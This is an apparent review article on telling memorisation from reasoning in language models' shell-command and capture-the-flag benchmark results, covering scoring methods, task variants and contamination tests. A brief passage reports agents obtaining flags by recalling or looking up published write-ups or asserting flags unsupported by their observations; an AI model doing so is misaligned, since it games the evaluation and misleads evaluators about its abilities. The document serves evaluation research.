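# Memorisation versus reasoning in language model performance on command-line and security tasks

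## What counts as memorisation and what counts as reasoning

A large language model learns to continue text from a very large number of examples, including software manuals, forum threads, program code and published solutions to exercises. When it writes a correct command or solves a security puzzle, it may have reproduced something close to its training text, which researchers call memorisation, or worked out the answer from the task itself, which they call reasoning. The difference determines how to interpret a good score, because a model that repeats published solutions will do well on published tasks but may do badly on a system that nobody has written about.

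### Commands, challenges and agents

The tasks take place in a terminal, where a user types instructions to a computer and reads text back. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the terminal from the shell, the program that interprets what the user types, and from command-line tools, the programs that a shell starts. A command begins with the name of a tool, followed by options that adjust what the tool does, usually short words with a hyphen in front. For example, `ls` lists the files in a directory, and `ls -l` also shows their sizes and dates. A pipe, written as a vertical bar, passes the output of one command to the next, so `ls | wc -l` counts the entries instead of printing them. A user can learn the common tools in a few weeks, but nobody learns all their combinations, so a user who needs an unusual one has to construct it.

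Most security tasks are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the organiser deliberately weakens a program or system and hides a secret string, the flag, in it. Participants solve the challenge by recovering the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) dates these competitions to the 1993 DEFCON hacker conference and describes two formats. In a Jeopardy competition, each challenge stands alone and ends in a flag, while in an Attack-Defense competition, teams protect their own systems and attack those of others. Language-model benchmarks mostly use Jeopardy challenges because a program can mark them by comparing two strings. After a competition, participants often publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge, and many of these include the flag.

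A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A model working in this loop is called an agent. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each turn of the loop into three operations. The agent reads its memory *m*<sub>t</sub> and produces a response that contains an action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The environment executes the action and returns an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>. The agent then adds the response and observation to its memory, which becomes *m*<sub>t+1</sub>. The trace of a run is the ordered record of its commands, outputs and written reasoning.

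An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on another, so evaluators often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. This figure rises with k even if the agent gets no better. If each attempt is independent and has a one-in-five chance of success, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 67%.

Four benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking, matter most here:

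- InterCode-CTF, which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, introduced, contains 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level.
- NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual competition. Shao and colleagues checked each by hand to make sure that it still ran and still had a solution.
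- Cybench contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions; the fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest. Zhang and colleagues took tasks from 2022 to 2024 so that more of them would postdate a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.
- Terminal-Bench covers terminal work in general, from system administration to data science, with some security. Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 consists of an instruction, a container (a sealed-off miniature computer), a set of tests and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes. The maintainers keep revising the set, and for version 4.0 Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, two of them on account of public solutions.

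Older test sets were narrower. *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces them back to NL2Bash, a 2018 collection for translating plain-language requests into shell commands. This kind of translation is still the simplest setting for testing what a model has memorised.

### One command

Suppose that a user wants every file over 10 MB that has changed in the last day. The usual tool is `find`, which GNU (2024), the free-software project that maintains a common version of it, documents in the manual *GNU Findutils*. According to the manual page from GNU, `find` walks through a directory tree and evaluates an expression for each file from left to right. A correct command is:

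```
find . -type f -size +10M -mtime -1
```

The dot stands for the current directory. `-type f` keeps ordinary files, `-size +10M` keeps those above 10 MB, and `-mtime -1` keeps those whose contents changed less than a day ago.

Voelker (2021), in *find -mtime will ignore large files*, quotes the sentence he added to the manual page to clarify the signs, which cause the difficulty: `+n` means greater than n, `-n` means less than n, and a bare `n` means exactly n. Since the tool counts age in whole days, `-mtime 1` finds files between one and two days old and misses everything from this morning. Beagle (1988), in *"find" and {a,c,m}time*, a Usenet post, explained the same rule to a user who had expected a plain `3` to cover the last three days. A Stack Overflow thread, *What do find -mtime -4*, explains it again using the manual's wording. Both the rule and worked examples of it have been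 in public text for close to forty years, and were very probably in the training data of any large model.

### From recall to reasoning

A model that answers the `find` request correctly may be using verbatim recall, template recall or transferable reasoning. In verbatim recall, it produces a stored answer, such as a known command line or a flag, without working it out. In template recall, it reuses a remembered solution pattern and fills in the details. In transferable reasoning, it works out a solution in a way that still succeeds when the task differs from the examples seen in training. These form a continuous range, and nobody has fixed how different a task must be before success on it counts as transfer.

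An agent can get a correct flag through memorisation, reasoning, a mix of the two, or neither. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) list the routes in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*: an agent may carry out the intended exploit, read a flag that the challenge left exposed, recall a public solution, look up a write-up, guess, or assert a flag that none of its observations supports.

Verbatim recall of a flag should be detectable, because the agent would submit the flag before doing anything to the target. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports an audit of successful runs for this pattern on NYU CTF Bench and a penetration-testing benchmark. The agents generally spent many steps inspecting the target, running tools and revising their attempts before they answered. This is evidence against verbatim recall, but much weaker evidence against template recall, since an agent following a remembered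 recipe also inspects, runs tools and revises. For a benchmark of publicly known vulnerabilities, the paper acknowledges that such activity cannot rule out earlier exposure to write-ups, advisories or exploit sketches.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their solutions or close equivalents in a model's training data. Close equivalents include semantic duplicates, which are training examples that mean the same as a test task but use different words or code. Contamination alone does not determine how a model behaves, because a model may have been trained on a solution once and retained none of it.

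### Three definitions of memorisation

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, find that researchers use "memorisation" in three different ways. In work on privacy and copyright, it means reproducing training data word for word, or nearly so. Other researchers define it as the effect that leaving out a particular training example has on the model's predictions. In studies of reasoning, it usually means that a model answers a familiar question correctly but fails on an altered version. Hong and colleagues adopt this last definition.

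The definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answer. If memorisation is defined as reproduction, a match between the `find` command and some web page proves very little. The command is short and the tool's syntax allows few ways of writing it, so someone who worked it out would write the same line as someone who copied it. But a long, arbitrary flag is practically impossible to guess, so an agent that prints one without having obtained it from the target has almost certainly seen it before.

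Dependence can be measured as the success rate of models trained with a given example minus the success rate of otherwise identical models trained without it. For the `find` command, this difference would be close to zero for any single web page, because so many others contain the same rule. Under this definition, a model could reproduce the line word for word without having memorised it from any particular page. For a flag that appears in only one write-up, the difference could equal the entire success rate. This is the most exact of the three definitions, but also the most expensive to apply, because it requires training models with and without the example.

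Testing whether a model fails when a task is altered requires no access to its training data, which makes this the practical test for commercial models. But a model that has not memorised the original task may still fail because the altered one is harder, and a model may succeed without reasoning because the altered task is also in its training data.

### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

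*Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), places a third category, comprehension, between memorisation and reasoning. It limits memorisation to the near-exact retrieval of a sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Memorisation in this sense should survive only small changes of wording. Comprehension is learned association. The model has learned which things go together, so its answer holds under paraphrase, but it has not searched for the answer step by step.

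They treat reasoning as search. From an input *x*, the solver passes through states *s*<sub>1</sub> = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), *s*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) and so on, and stops at the first step *k* where a test *H*(*x*, *s*<sub>k</sub>) equals 1, meaning that it has reached the goal. A chain of steps, however long, counts as reasoning only if both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. One of their everyday examples is looking something up in a file system.

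Under this scheme, contamination changes what a test measures. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A model that has seen three such questions may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as a familiar pattern, so the test measures comprehension instead of reasoning. If the training data included the test question or a near-duplicate, the test measures only memorisation. A correct answer gets the same mark in every case, and they conclude that evaluators should examine the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

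Comprehension in this sense is close to template recall. The guide defines reasoning by the procedure used, however, whereas transferable reasoning is defined by whether performance survives a change to the task. An experienced administrator who types the `find` command without having to search for it has not reasoned by the guide's definition, yet would cope with almost any change to the task. An agent might instead follow a memorised checklist, branching on each output and stopping when a flag appears. This meets the formal definition of search, but the agent may fail as soon as a challenge requires a step that is not on the list. Survival under change therefore seems the better criterion for predicting performance on unfamiliar systems, while the guide's definition is more useful for deciding what to look for in an existing trace.

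### What a solver is entitled to know

A solver cannot work out the name of the option `-mtime` by reasoning. Somebody chose the name, so the solver must either have seen it before or look it up. Nwadike and colleagues argue similarly that a reader who has never come across the name of a logical fallacy cannot derive it from a quiz question that asks for it. It is therefore legitimate to know that a command exists, what its options do and how to specify megabytes in it. Employers expect this knowledge of system administrators, and it would be odd to call it cheating in a model.

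Memorisation is a problem when a model recalls a stored answer instead of using the ability the test was meant to measure. A remembered flag is useless outside its own challenge, whereas a remembered technique may work on another system with the same weakness.

Most solutions involve both recall and reasoning. In the `find` task, the solver recalls `-size` and `-mtime`, but then has to turn "in the last day" into a sign and a number and join the two conditions. Hong and colleagues compared models' internal activations on reasoning-heavy and memory-heavy questions. They found a boundary between the two groups, and questions from two programming benchmarks fell near it in two base models. They take this to mean that coding draws on both abilities. The evidence is indirect, because a question that drew strongly on neither might also fall near the boundary. Still, even a one-line command has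 parts that the solver must remember and parts that it can work out, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole solution was memorised or reasoned, but one can ask which changes to the task the solver could still handle.

### Four variants

A variant is a changed version of a task, made to test whether success survives the change. The `find` task allows at least four, and the correct answers look like this:

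```
original        find . -type f -size +10M -mtime -1
new values      find . -type f -size +250M -mtime -3
combination     find . -type f -size +10M -mtime -1 -printf '%s %p\n' | sort -rn | head -n 5
renamed         seek . -kind f -bulk +10M -age -1
reversed signs  find . -type f -size -10M -mtime +1
```

**New values.** The request is now for files over 250 MB that changed in the last three days. A solver that has only the stored command prints the old numbers and fails. A solver that reasons and a solver that fills in a template both use the new numbers, so success on this variant rules out only verbatim recall.

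Asking for the five largest of the original files, biggest first, with their sizes, tests **a new combination** of commands. A memorising solver is likely to give the familiar command and stop there, or to add a remembered ending that does not fit, such as a `sort` that orders the files by name because it never received their sizes. A reasoning solver recognises that `sort` needs the sizes as input, makes `find` print them, sorts them as numbers and keeps five lines. However, lists of the largest files are a common request, so a solver might pass by recalling a stored pipeline. Success on a rarer combination is stronger evidence of reasoning.

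The tester renames `find` to `seek`, renames its options, and supplies a manual. A solver relying on memory types `find` and gets an error, while one that reasons reads the manual and finds the equivalents. Terminal-Bench has included a similar task, New Encrypt Command, from the start. It supplies an unfamiliar encryption tool with instructions, and in the run that the developers describe, the agent used the tool's help option to learn how it worked. The developers rate the task as easy. Passing the renamed `find` test would be limited evidence of reasoning, since a solver can write the usual command and swap in the new names one for one without considering what they mean.

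**Reversed signs.** The old names return, but the manual now defines `+n` as "less than n" and `-n` as "greater than n", and the tester installs a version of the tool that behaves this way. This is a counterfactual task, meaning that its rules differ from the usual ones and the habitual answer is wrong. A solver that answers from habit gives the original command, which now returns small files that nobody has changed for at least two days, without an error message. A solver that reasons reverses both signs. A solver that reverses only the sign on the size has understood only half of the rule.

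Evaluators should interpret failure on the reversed task with some caution, because a solver might think the manual contains a misprint, which everything it has learned about `find` would support. Success also needs careful interpretation if the solver is an agent, because it can run the usual command, see tiny files in the output and flip the signs by trial and error. Evaluators have to look at the agent's first command as well as its last to find out whether it applied the written rule.

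All four variants call for a different command from the original. If a task comes with a program, as many CTF challenges do, a tester can instead apply a semantics-preserving transformation, which changes the program's text but not what it does. The old solution then remains valid. With either method, the tester measures the variant gap, which is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. If a model solves 90% of the originals and 50% of the variants, the gap is 40 percentage points.

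On the original request, a solver that has stored the command line, one that fills in a template and one that works from the meaning of the options all write the same command. A grader that executes the command gets the same list of files each time and gives every solver full marks, so it is impossible to tell from one score on the original task which method a solver used.

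## What a correct shell command shows

In most tests of command-line skill, a model translates a plain-language request into a command, and an evaluator compares it with a reference command. Most requests have several correct answers, so the score depends heavily on how the evaluator compares the commands.

### From matching text to comparing behaviour

The 2018 NL2Bash collection contains 9,305 requests with matching commands. Early evaluations compared a model's command directly with the single reference command. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a better scoring rule, introduced in a 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The rule broke each command into parts and scored the choice of tools, their order and the number of options, but it did not involve running the command.

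Later benchmarks instead test functional equivalence, so two different commands count as equal if they do the same thing. The evaluator runs the reference command *b* and the model's command *b′* in identical copies of an environment *e*, producing outcomes *o* = *g*(*b*, *e*) and *o′* = *g*(*b′*, *e*). An outcome consists of the text the command prints and the changes it makes to the system. A check *m*(*t*, *o*, *o′*) returns 1 if the two outcomes are equivalent for the task *t*, and 0 otherwise. No program can decide in general whether two shell commands behave alike in every environment, so evaluators compare them in a single environment.

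Every scoring method can make mistakes in both directions:

| Scoring method | A correct answer it can reject | A wrong answer it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the characters | `find . -size +10M -type f` for `find . -type f -size +10M` | `-mtime +1` for `-mtime -1`, one character apart |
| Compare tools and options | an `awk` command that does the work of a `sed` command | `-mtime +1` for `-mtime -1`, because the tool and the option match |
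| Run both and compare the printed text | `du -d 0 -h` for `du -s .`, which reports the same disk usage in another format | a command that omits `-size +10M`, if every recent file in the test directory is large |
| Run both and compare the meaning of the output | a correct result in a layout that the checking model misreads | a word count of the wrong file, because the output looks similar |

Text matching also favours verbatim recall, because a model that has memorised the NL2Bash command gets full marks while one that works out an equivalent command loses some. Scoring by functional equivalence removes this bias, but it still cannot distinguish recall from reasoning.

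### The 2025 translation study

Westenfelder and colleagues started from InterCode-Bash, a set of 224 pairs, each a request and a Bash command, that an earlier group had taken from NL2Bash and given environments to run in. They checked every pair by hand and found problems in 113. Eleven were duplicates. The others had an impossible request, a command that did not fulfil the request, or an environment that lacked something the command needed. The team repaired what it could and added tasks with the help of Bash tutorials and books, bringing the total to 300. They then wrote a second correct command for each task, which makes 600 verified pairs but only 300 different requests. The work took more than 100 hours.

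They also assembled 40,939 training pairs from NL2Bash, three other public collections and tldr-pages, a set of example commands. To keep test material out, they removed 917 entries that matched a test request or command exactly, or whose request was very close in meaning to a test request. They measured closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. This filtering protects the study's own training experiments, but it could not change the data on which OpenAI or Meta had already trained their models. Those models may well have seen many of the tasks, which come from a public collection, tutorials and books.

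The equivalence check runs both commands, then gives a language model the request, the commands and their outputs, and asks whether the second command accomplishes the task. The team tested this on the 300 pairs of equivalent commands and on 300 non-equivalent pairs, made by matching each command with one from ten rows away in the dataset. GPT-4 judged 95% of the pairs correctly when given the outputs and 76% when given only the commands. The 2020 competition's rule was right on 60% of all pairs but on only a fifth of the equivalent ones. InterCode-Bash's method, which runs the commands and compares the printed text, was right on 82%. To score models, the team used a version that compares embeddings of the outputs and was 90% accurate.

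The main results, in per cent of tasks solved, were:

| Model | Basic prompt | Formatting removed | 25 examples in the prompt | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 73 | 73 | – |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 68 | 73 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 67 | 69 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 61 | 62 | 62 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 26 | 58 | 50 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46 | 53 | 56 | 40 |
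| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12 | 32 | 34 | 37 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The differences between columns are more useful. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 32 percentage points when the evaluators extracted its command from the surrounding formatting, so many of its apparent failures were formatting problems rather than errors in Bash. In six of the seven models that the team trained further on the 40,939 pairs, the training gave a lower score than extracting the command did. The team blames limited computing power for the losses in the larger models, so these results are weak evidence about whether more examples help.

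Westenfelder and colleagues measured the probability that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to each token of the reference commands. The first token, which names the tool, was on average four orders of magnitude less probable than the tokens after it. Given the tool's name, the model assigned high probability to the correct options and arguments. Memorising the command would produce this pattern, but so would knowing the tool's syntax well. A tendency to begin answers with an explanation or formatting would also lower the first token's probability.

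### Realistic mistakes and a second scoring method

A command from ten rows away belongs to an unrelated task, so almost any check can reject it. *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, replaced these easy cases with mistakes a model might make, such as deleting every file in a directory when the request covered only the text files. With these mistakes, the best similarity threshold for the embedding model used in the 2025 study was 0.92. That study accepted anything above 0.75, so its scores may be somewhat too high. Jacobs and colleagues did not retest the version in which GPT-4 is the judge, so its 95% accuracy applies only to the easy cases.

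Jacobs and colleagues found another fault in how earlier benchmarks divided the marks. InterCode-Bash and its successor gave one third for the printed output and two thirds for changes to files, whatever the task. On a task that asked only for printed output, a command that printed nonsense and changed nothing still received two thirds of the marks. The benchmarks also monitored only some directories, so a command that listed the right files and then deleted the system's configuration directory could get a perfect score. Jacobs and colleagues monitored most of the file system and scored each task on the kind of result it asked for. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted commands that are correct with the share of correct commands that are accepted. On the realistic mistakes, the task-specific scoring, together with a better embedding model and similarity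 threshold, raised F1 from 0.735 to 0.798, which still leaves a good deal of error.

With this method, they tested 22 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and ten ways of prompting them on the 2025 tasks. They left out twelve tasks they could not score reliably. A model had three turns per attempt and could see the output of its commands. A task counted as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. The best result was 82%, from Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71% with the simple prompt, compared with 46% in the 2025 study. The extra turns and different scoring probably explain most of this difference, which is larger than many of the gaps between models.

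Jacobs and colleagues also gave the models manual pages. If a model fails because it does not remember an option, the manual should help. When the evaluators used the reference solution to select the right pages, the average over all models was 62%, against 60% with the simple prompt. The gain is small, especially since the choice of page also revealed which tool to use, so lack of factual knowledge was probably not the main obstacle. But the evaluators cut long pages at about 4,000 tokens, so the option a model needed may sometimes have been missing, and small models may not make good use of long documents.

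### Success by frequency

Both studies report one average for each model and prompting method. This average can be high because a few very common commands make up most of the tasks. Real use is concentrated in the same way. In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) found that 86 commands covered 85% of the commands in logs of attackers' sessions. A model can do well on such a sample by remembering a modest number of patterns.

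An evaluator can instead report success by how often the command, the option and the combination occur in public text. Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, but counts from public scripts and forums can serve as a substitute. The following numbers are invented. A model solves 160 of 200 tasks, or 80%:

| Frequency in public text | By command | By option | By combination |
|---|---|---|---|
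| Common | 126 of 140 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Uncommon | 26 of 40 (65%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Rare | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Giving each frequency group of commands equal weight would lower the average from 80% to 65%. The 80% figure is more relevant to everyday administration, and the 65% figure is more relevant to work with unusual tools.

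The three columns also need different interpretations. A model that fails on a rare command may simply not know the command's name. With a rare combination of common parts, the model probably knows every part but has probably not seen the whole line. If it handles `find`, `-printf` and `sort` well separately but fails when a request requires all three, it has difficulty combining them. The third column is therefore the most useful for studying reasoning, provided that the evaluator also tests the parts separately.

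Before counting an option, the evaluator should check that it does something. Ragsdale and Boppana point out that in `uname -a -s -r`, which prints information about the system, the last two options have no effect because `-a` already includes them. They measure such redundancy by removing arguments in every possible way and running what remains. Let *k* be the number of arguments left, and let Δ be 1 if the behaviour changes and 0 if it does not. The score is

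*R* = Σ *k*Δ / Σ *k*.

In this example, keeping only `-a` (*k* = 1), `-a -s` (*k* = 2) or `-a -r` (*k* = 2) leaves the output unchanged. Keeping only `-s` (*k* = 1), `-r` (*k* = 1) or `-s -r` (*k* = 2) changes it. The bare command has a weight of zero. The score is therefore 4/9, or about 0.44, while a command in which every removal changes the output scores 1. Without this check, a model could appear to have mastered a rare option when it had only added it to a command that worked without it.

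A lower score on rare commands does not prove that the model relies on memory, because rare commands are often harder. They tend to have less familiar syntax and to appear in more complicated requests. Suppose that on tasks needing one option, a model solves 95% of those with common commands and 90% of those with rare ones, and that on tasks needing three options, it solves 60% and 55%. Rarity then lowers the score by five points at either level of difficulty. If 80 of 100 common tasks need one option and the other 20 need three, while the rare tasks have the reverse split, the totals are 88% and 62%, and rarity appears to lower the score by 26 points.

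Evaluators can reduce this confusion by comparing tasks with the same number of options and pipes, or tasks that take experienced people about the same time. Matching does not remove every difference, and small groups, such as the 20 rare commands above, leave wide margins of error. Researchers who train a model themselves can leave some commands out of its training data, which separates exposure from difficulty far better than matching does.

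### Stating, predicting and composing

A person who knows `find` can usually state that `-mtime` tests when a file's contents last changed, predict which files in a given directory `find . -mtime 1` will list, and compose a command that finds yesterday's files. A model may be much better at some of these tasks than others. Stating the fact requires only recall. Unless the model has seen the same case before, predicting requires applying the rule to particular files, and composing requires working from a goal to a command.

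In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Knowledge in Specific Domains*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Famà (2025) built a Bash benchmark with 300 questions each on factual, conceptual and practical knowledge. The factual questions ask what role a command plays in a given line and offer four answers. The conceptual questions show a line and ask which of six others performs the same kind of operation on the same kind of target. The practical questions ask the model to write a script. Average scores over three families of models were 89.4% on the factual questions, 71.3% on the conceptual and 67.4% on the practical. Famà concludes that models recall facts better than they apply them.

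The three percentages are on different scales. A model that guesses gets 25% of the factual and about 17% of the conceptual questions right. Correcting a score *s* for guessing among *n* possible answers, with (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*), gives about 86% for the factual questions and 66% for the conceptual ones, so guessing does not explain the gap between them. The practical figure comes from a language model that graded each script against a list of criteria without running it, so it is not a share of correct answers. When Famà used GPT-4.1 as a judge, it gave scripts higher marks than GPT-5 did. GPT-4.1 had also generated the questions and reference solutions.

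Which of the last two scores is higher also depends on the model family. OpenAI's models averaged 82.4% on conceptual and 85.5% on practical questions, while DeepSeek's averaged 77.8% and 64.5%. All three families did best on the factual questions, so that result is fairly solid, but there is little basis for ranking the other two abilities. The conceptual questions do not test prediction either, since a model can identify two commands as serving the same purpose without being able to predict their output.

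Ragsdale and Boppana tested whether models could predict the results of commands without running them. They took 357 inputs from the logs of honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders type, and ran them in a controlled environment. The models had to predict the printed output and any changes to the system. Evaluators ignored differences in spacing and in the particular numbers. GPT-4.1-mini, which received a description of the system, predicted 24.7% of the results exactly. CodeT5, a much smaller model with 220 million parameters, predicted 45.7% after training on 500,000 commands with their recorded results.

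The way the researchers generated the training examples mattered more than the number of examples. CodeT5 reached 35.3% with 100,000 examples that followed each command's own grammar, but only 24.1% with 500,000 examples adapted from an existing collection of commands. Training on well-chosen examples can therefore improve prediction a great deal. CodeT5 produced its predictions without a written chain of steps, so it may have relied on the learned association that Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension. The researchers generated the training commands independently of the test, but short commands such as `uname -a` could easily occur in both.

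Exact prediction is also a strict standard, because a model may understand a command and still get a column heading wrong. When the researchers measured how similar the predicted text was to the real output, GPT-4.1-mini scored 59.3% and CodeT5 scored 73.5%. The two models scored almost the same on changes to the system.

Testing all three abilities on the same option is more informative. If a model writes `-mtime -1` correctly but cannot predict which files the option will match, it may have reused a familiar line. This is less likely if the model can also predict the option's effect on an unfamiliar set of files. Evaluators should ask for simple predictions, such as file names alone, so that they don't mistake formatting errors for a lack of understanding.

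### Why the form of a question does not settle the matter

Some benchmarks label their questions to separate recall from reasoning. *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,823 multiple-choice and 3,087 short-answer questions on computer security. GPT-4 labelled them as either knowledge retention, for straightforward questions about existing knowledge, or logical reasoning, for questions whose answer a model must infer from the information given. It put 90.8% of the multiple-choice questions in the first class. GPT-4o correctly answered 91.8% of the knowledge questions and 82.8% of the reasoning questions. For o1-preview, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, the figures were 89.9% and 85.9%.

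These results suggest that the reasoning questions are harder, but a hard question may still be answerable from memory. In one question that SecBench labels as logical reasoning, an organisation learns of serious weaknesses in a file-transfer service and shuts the service down. The model must classify this as risk reduction, avoidance, transfer or acceptance. Anyone who has memorised the textbook definitions can pick "avoidance". Part of SecBench's material comes from real examinations and books, so a model may also have seen some of the questions before.

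A rule that classed every question containing a specific Linux command as logical reasoning would misclassify some questions. "Which option of `find` selects files by modification time?" can be answered only from memory or the manual. "A file changed 30 hours ago; does `-mtime 1` match it?" requires a small calculation. The answer is yes, because `find` counts 30 hours as one full day. But a model that has seen this example in a forum can skip the calculation. The wording of a question can show which steps would lead to the answer, but whether a model needs those steps depends on its training data.

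### From single commands to workflows

Models usually succeed less often when a task requires a series of commands. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 82% of the single-command tasks, whereas Jacobs and colleagues cite a score of 6.6% on Terminal-Bench for a 235-billion-parameter one. The two tests differ in much more than length, but a high score on single commands does not guarantee success on longer tasks.

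*TerminalWorld* tests longer work with tasks drawn from 80,870 terminal sessions that people had recorded and shared. A language model turned suitable recordings into requests that describe the desired result without naming the commands. An agent then rebuilt the environments and wrote tests, which had to accept the original solution and reject an untouched system and an incomplete solution. This left 1,530 tasks, some with more than 50 steps. The tasks use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench.

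Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, attempted 200 of these tasks that the researchers had checked by hand, and the best model solved 62.5%. The models' scores correlated only weakly (0.20) with their scores on Terminal-Bench. With so few models this correlation is uncertain, but it gives some reason to doubt that one benchmark of expert-written tasks can represent terminal work in general. The researchers make the same criticism of LongCLI-Bench, another expert-written set.

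The agents often used different commands from the person in the recording, with a median overlap of 21.4%. This is evidence that they were not replaying the recorded session from memory, though an agent could still have followed another remembered procedure. Most of the recordings were planned demonstrations, and tasks that people choose to demonstrate are likely to have written tutorials as well.

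A longer task can be harder without requiring more reasoning. An agent that carries out each step correctly 95% of the time, and cannot recover from errors, completes 20 independent steps only about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>), even if it has memorised every step. An agent may also finish a long installation by following a well-known recipe. To test reasoning, an evaluator could give an agent two tasks of the same length, one that follows a common recipe and one in which a later step depends on something the agent can discover only on the system itself.

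## Testing whether the tasks were in the training data

A model can recall a solution only if the solution was in its training data, so an evaluator who suspects memorisation can start by checking whether it was there. Some methods search the training text, while others look for traces of it in the model's probabilities or answers.

### Searching for overlapping text

An overlap search needs the test tasks, their solutions and the training text. A program lists every run of *n* consecutive words, called an n-gram, in each task and solution, and looks for each one in the training text. It reports the share of n-grams it finds, and the evaluator treats a task as contaminated if that share exceeds a chosen threshold.

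With *n* = 5, the command `find . -type f -size +10M -mtime -1` contains four n-grams. Suppose the training text includes these two lines:

```
find . -type f -size +10M -mtime -7
find . -mtime -1 -size +10M -type f
```

The line ending in `-7` is wrong because it covers a week instead of a day, but it shares three of the four n-grams. The other line is correct but lists the conditions in a different order, so it shares none. Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches, but a window of 13 words, a common choice for ordinary prose, is longer than the whole command.

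Text searches can also miss reworded tasks. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which rephrased test items passed n-gram filters, yet training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. Outsiders can usually search only the public web, where a match shows that the developer could have used the page but does not prove that it did.

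### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random marker, such as 32 hexadecimal digits, that benchmark makers put in every file. Model developers can search for the marker before training and discard any document that contains it. After training, a tester can give the model the words that normally precede the marker and ask it to continue. Nobody can guess 32 random digits, so a correct continuation is practically proof that the marker was in the training data.

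If the tester can see the model's token probabilities, they can also detect a partial memory of the canary. They generate 999 other random strings in the same format and rank all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the model has never seen the canary, the chance that it ranks first is one in 1,000.

But a model may have learned the canary from a web page that discusses it, without seeing any of the tasks. The opposite is probably more common with CTFs, because a participant who publishes a write-up copies the challenge and the flag but has no reason to copy the canary. The developer's filter then misses the write-up, and the model may know the flag without knowing the canary. Adding a canary to an old challenge also doesn't mark the copies already online.

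### Membership tests

A membership test estimates from a model's probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. Min-K% Prob, which dates from 2023, relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, while training tends to remove such surprises. The tester feeds in a text of tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub>, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and keeps the set *L* of the *k*% with the lowest probabilities. The score is the average of their logarithms:

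Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*L*|) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>), summed over the tokens in *L*.

For a text of ten tokens and *k* = 20, *L* contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the score is about −3.8 in natural logarithms. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4. A higher score indicates that the model is more likely to have seen the text in training. The tester classifies the text by comparing its score with a threshold.

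Conventional text can score high on a membership test without having been in the training data. Westenfelder and colleagues found that a small Llama model assigns high probability to a command's options and arguments once the tool's name is known. A membership test would therefore tend to classify an ordinary `find` command as familiar even if the model had never seen that exact line. These tests work better on long write-ups with unusual wording.

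To set the threshold, the tester needs some texts known to be in the training data and some known not to be. If the texts outside the training data are all more recent, the test may distinguish old topics from new ones rather than training texts from other texts. The method cannot be used on the many commercial services that do not reveal the probabilities of the tokens in a user's text.

### Unusually uniform answers

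Dong and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that needs only the model's outputs. The tester first has the model generate an answer by always taking the most probable next token, then samples many more answers with some randomness. The tester counts the edits between each sample and the first answer, and calculates the share of samples that are nearly identical to it. A high share suggests that the model has memorised one particular text.

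This inference is reasonable for programs of 20 or 30 lines, which people can write in many ways, but poor for short commands, which leave little room for variation. The method can also miss contamination if a model has learned several solutions to the same task and alternates between them. Milner and colleagues object that detectors based on output statistics assess a benchmark as a whole, not individual solves.

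### Withholding the files

A tester can also remove something that a solver needs, such as the program under analysis, and ask for the answer anyway. This works on any model that accepts questions. A high share of correct answers suggests memorisation, unless the model could have guessed them. To allow for guessing, the tester needs comparison tasks that are equally easy to guess but less likely to have been in the training data.

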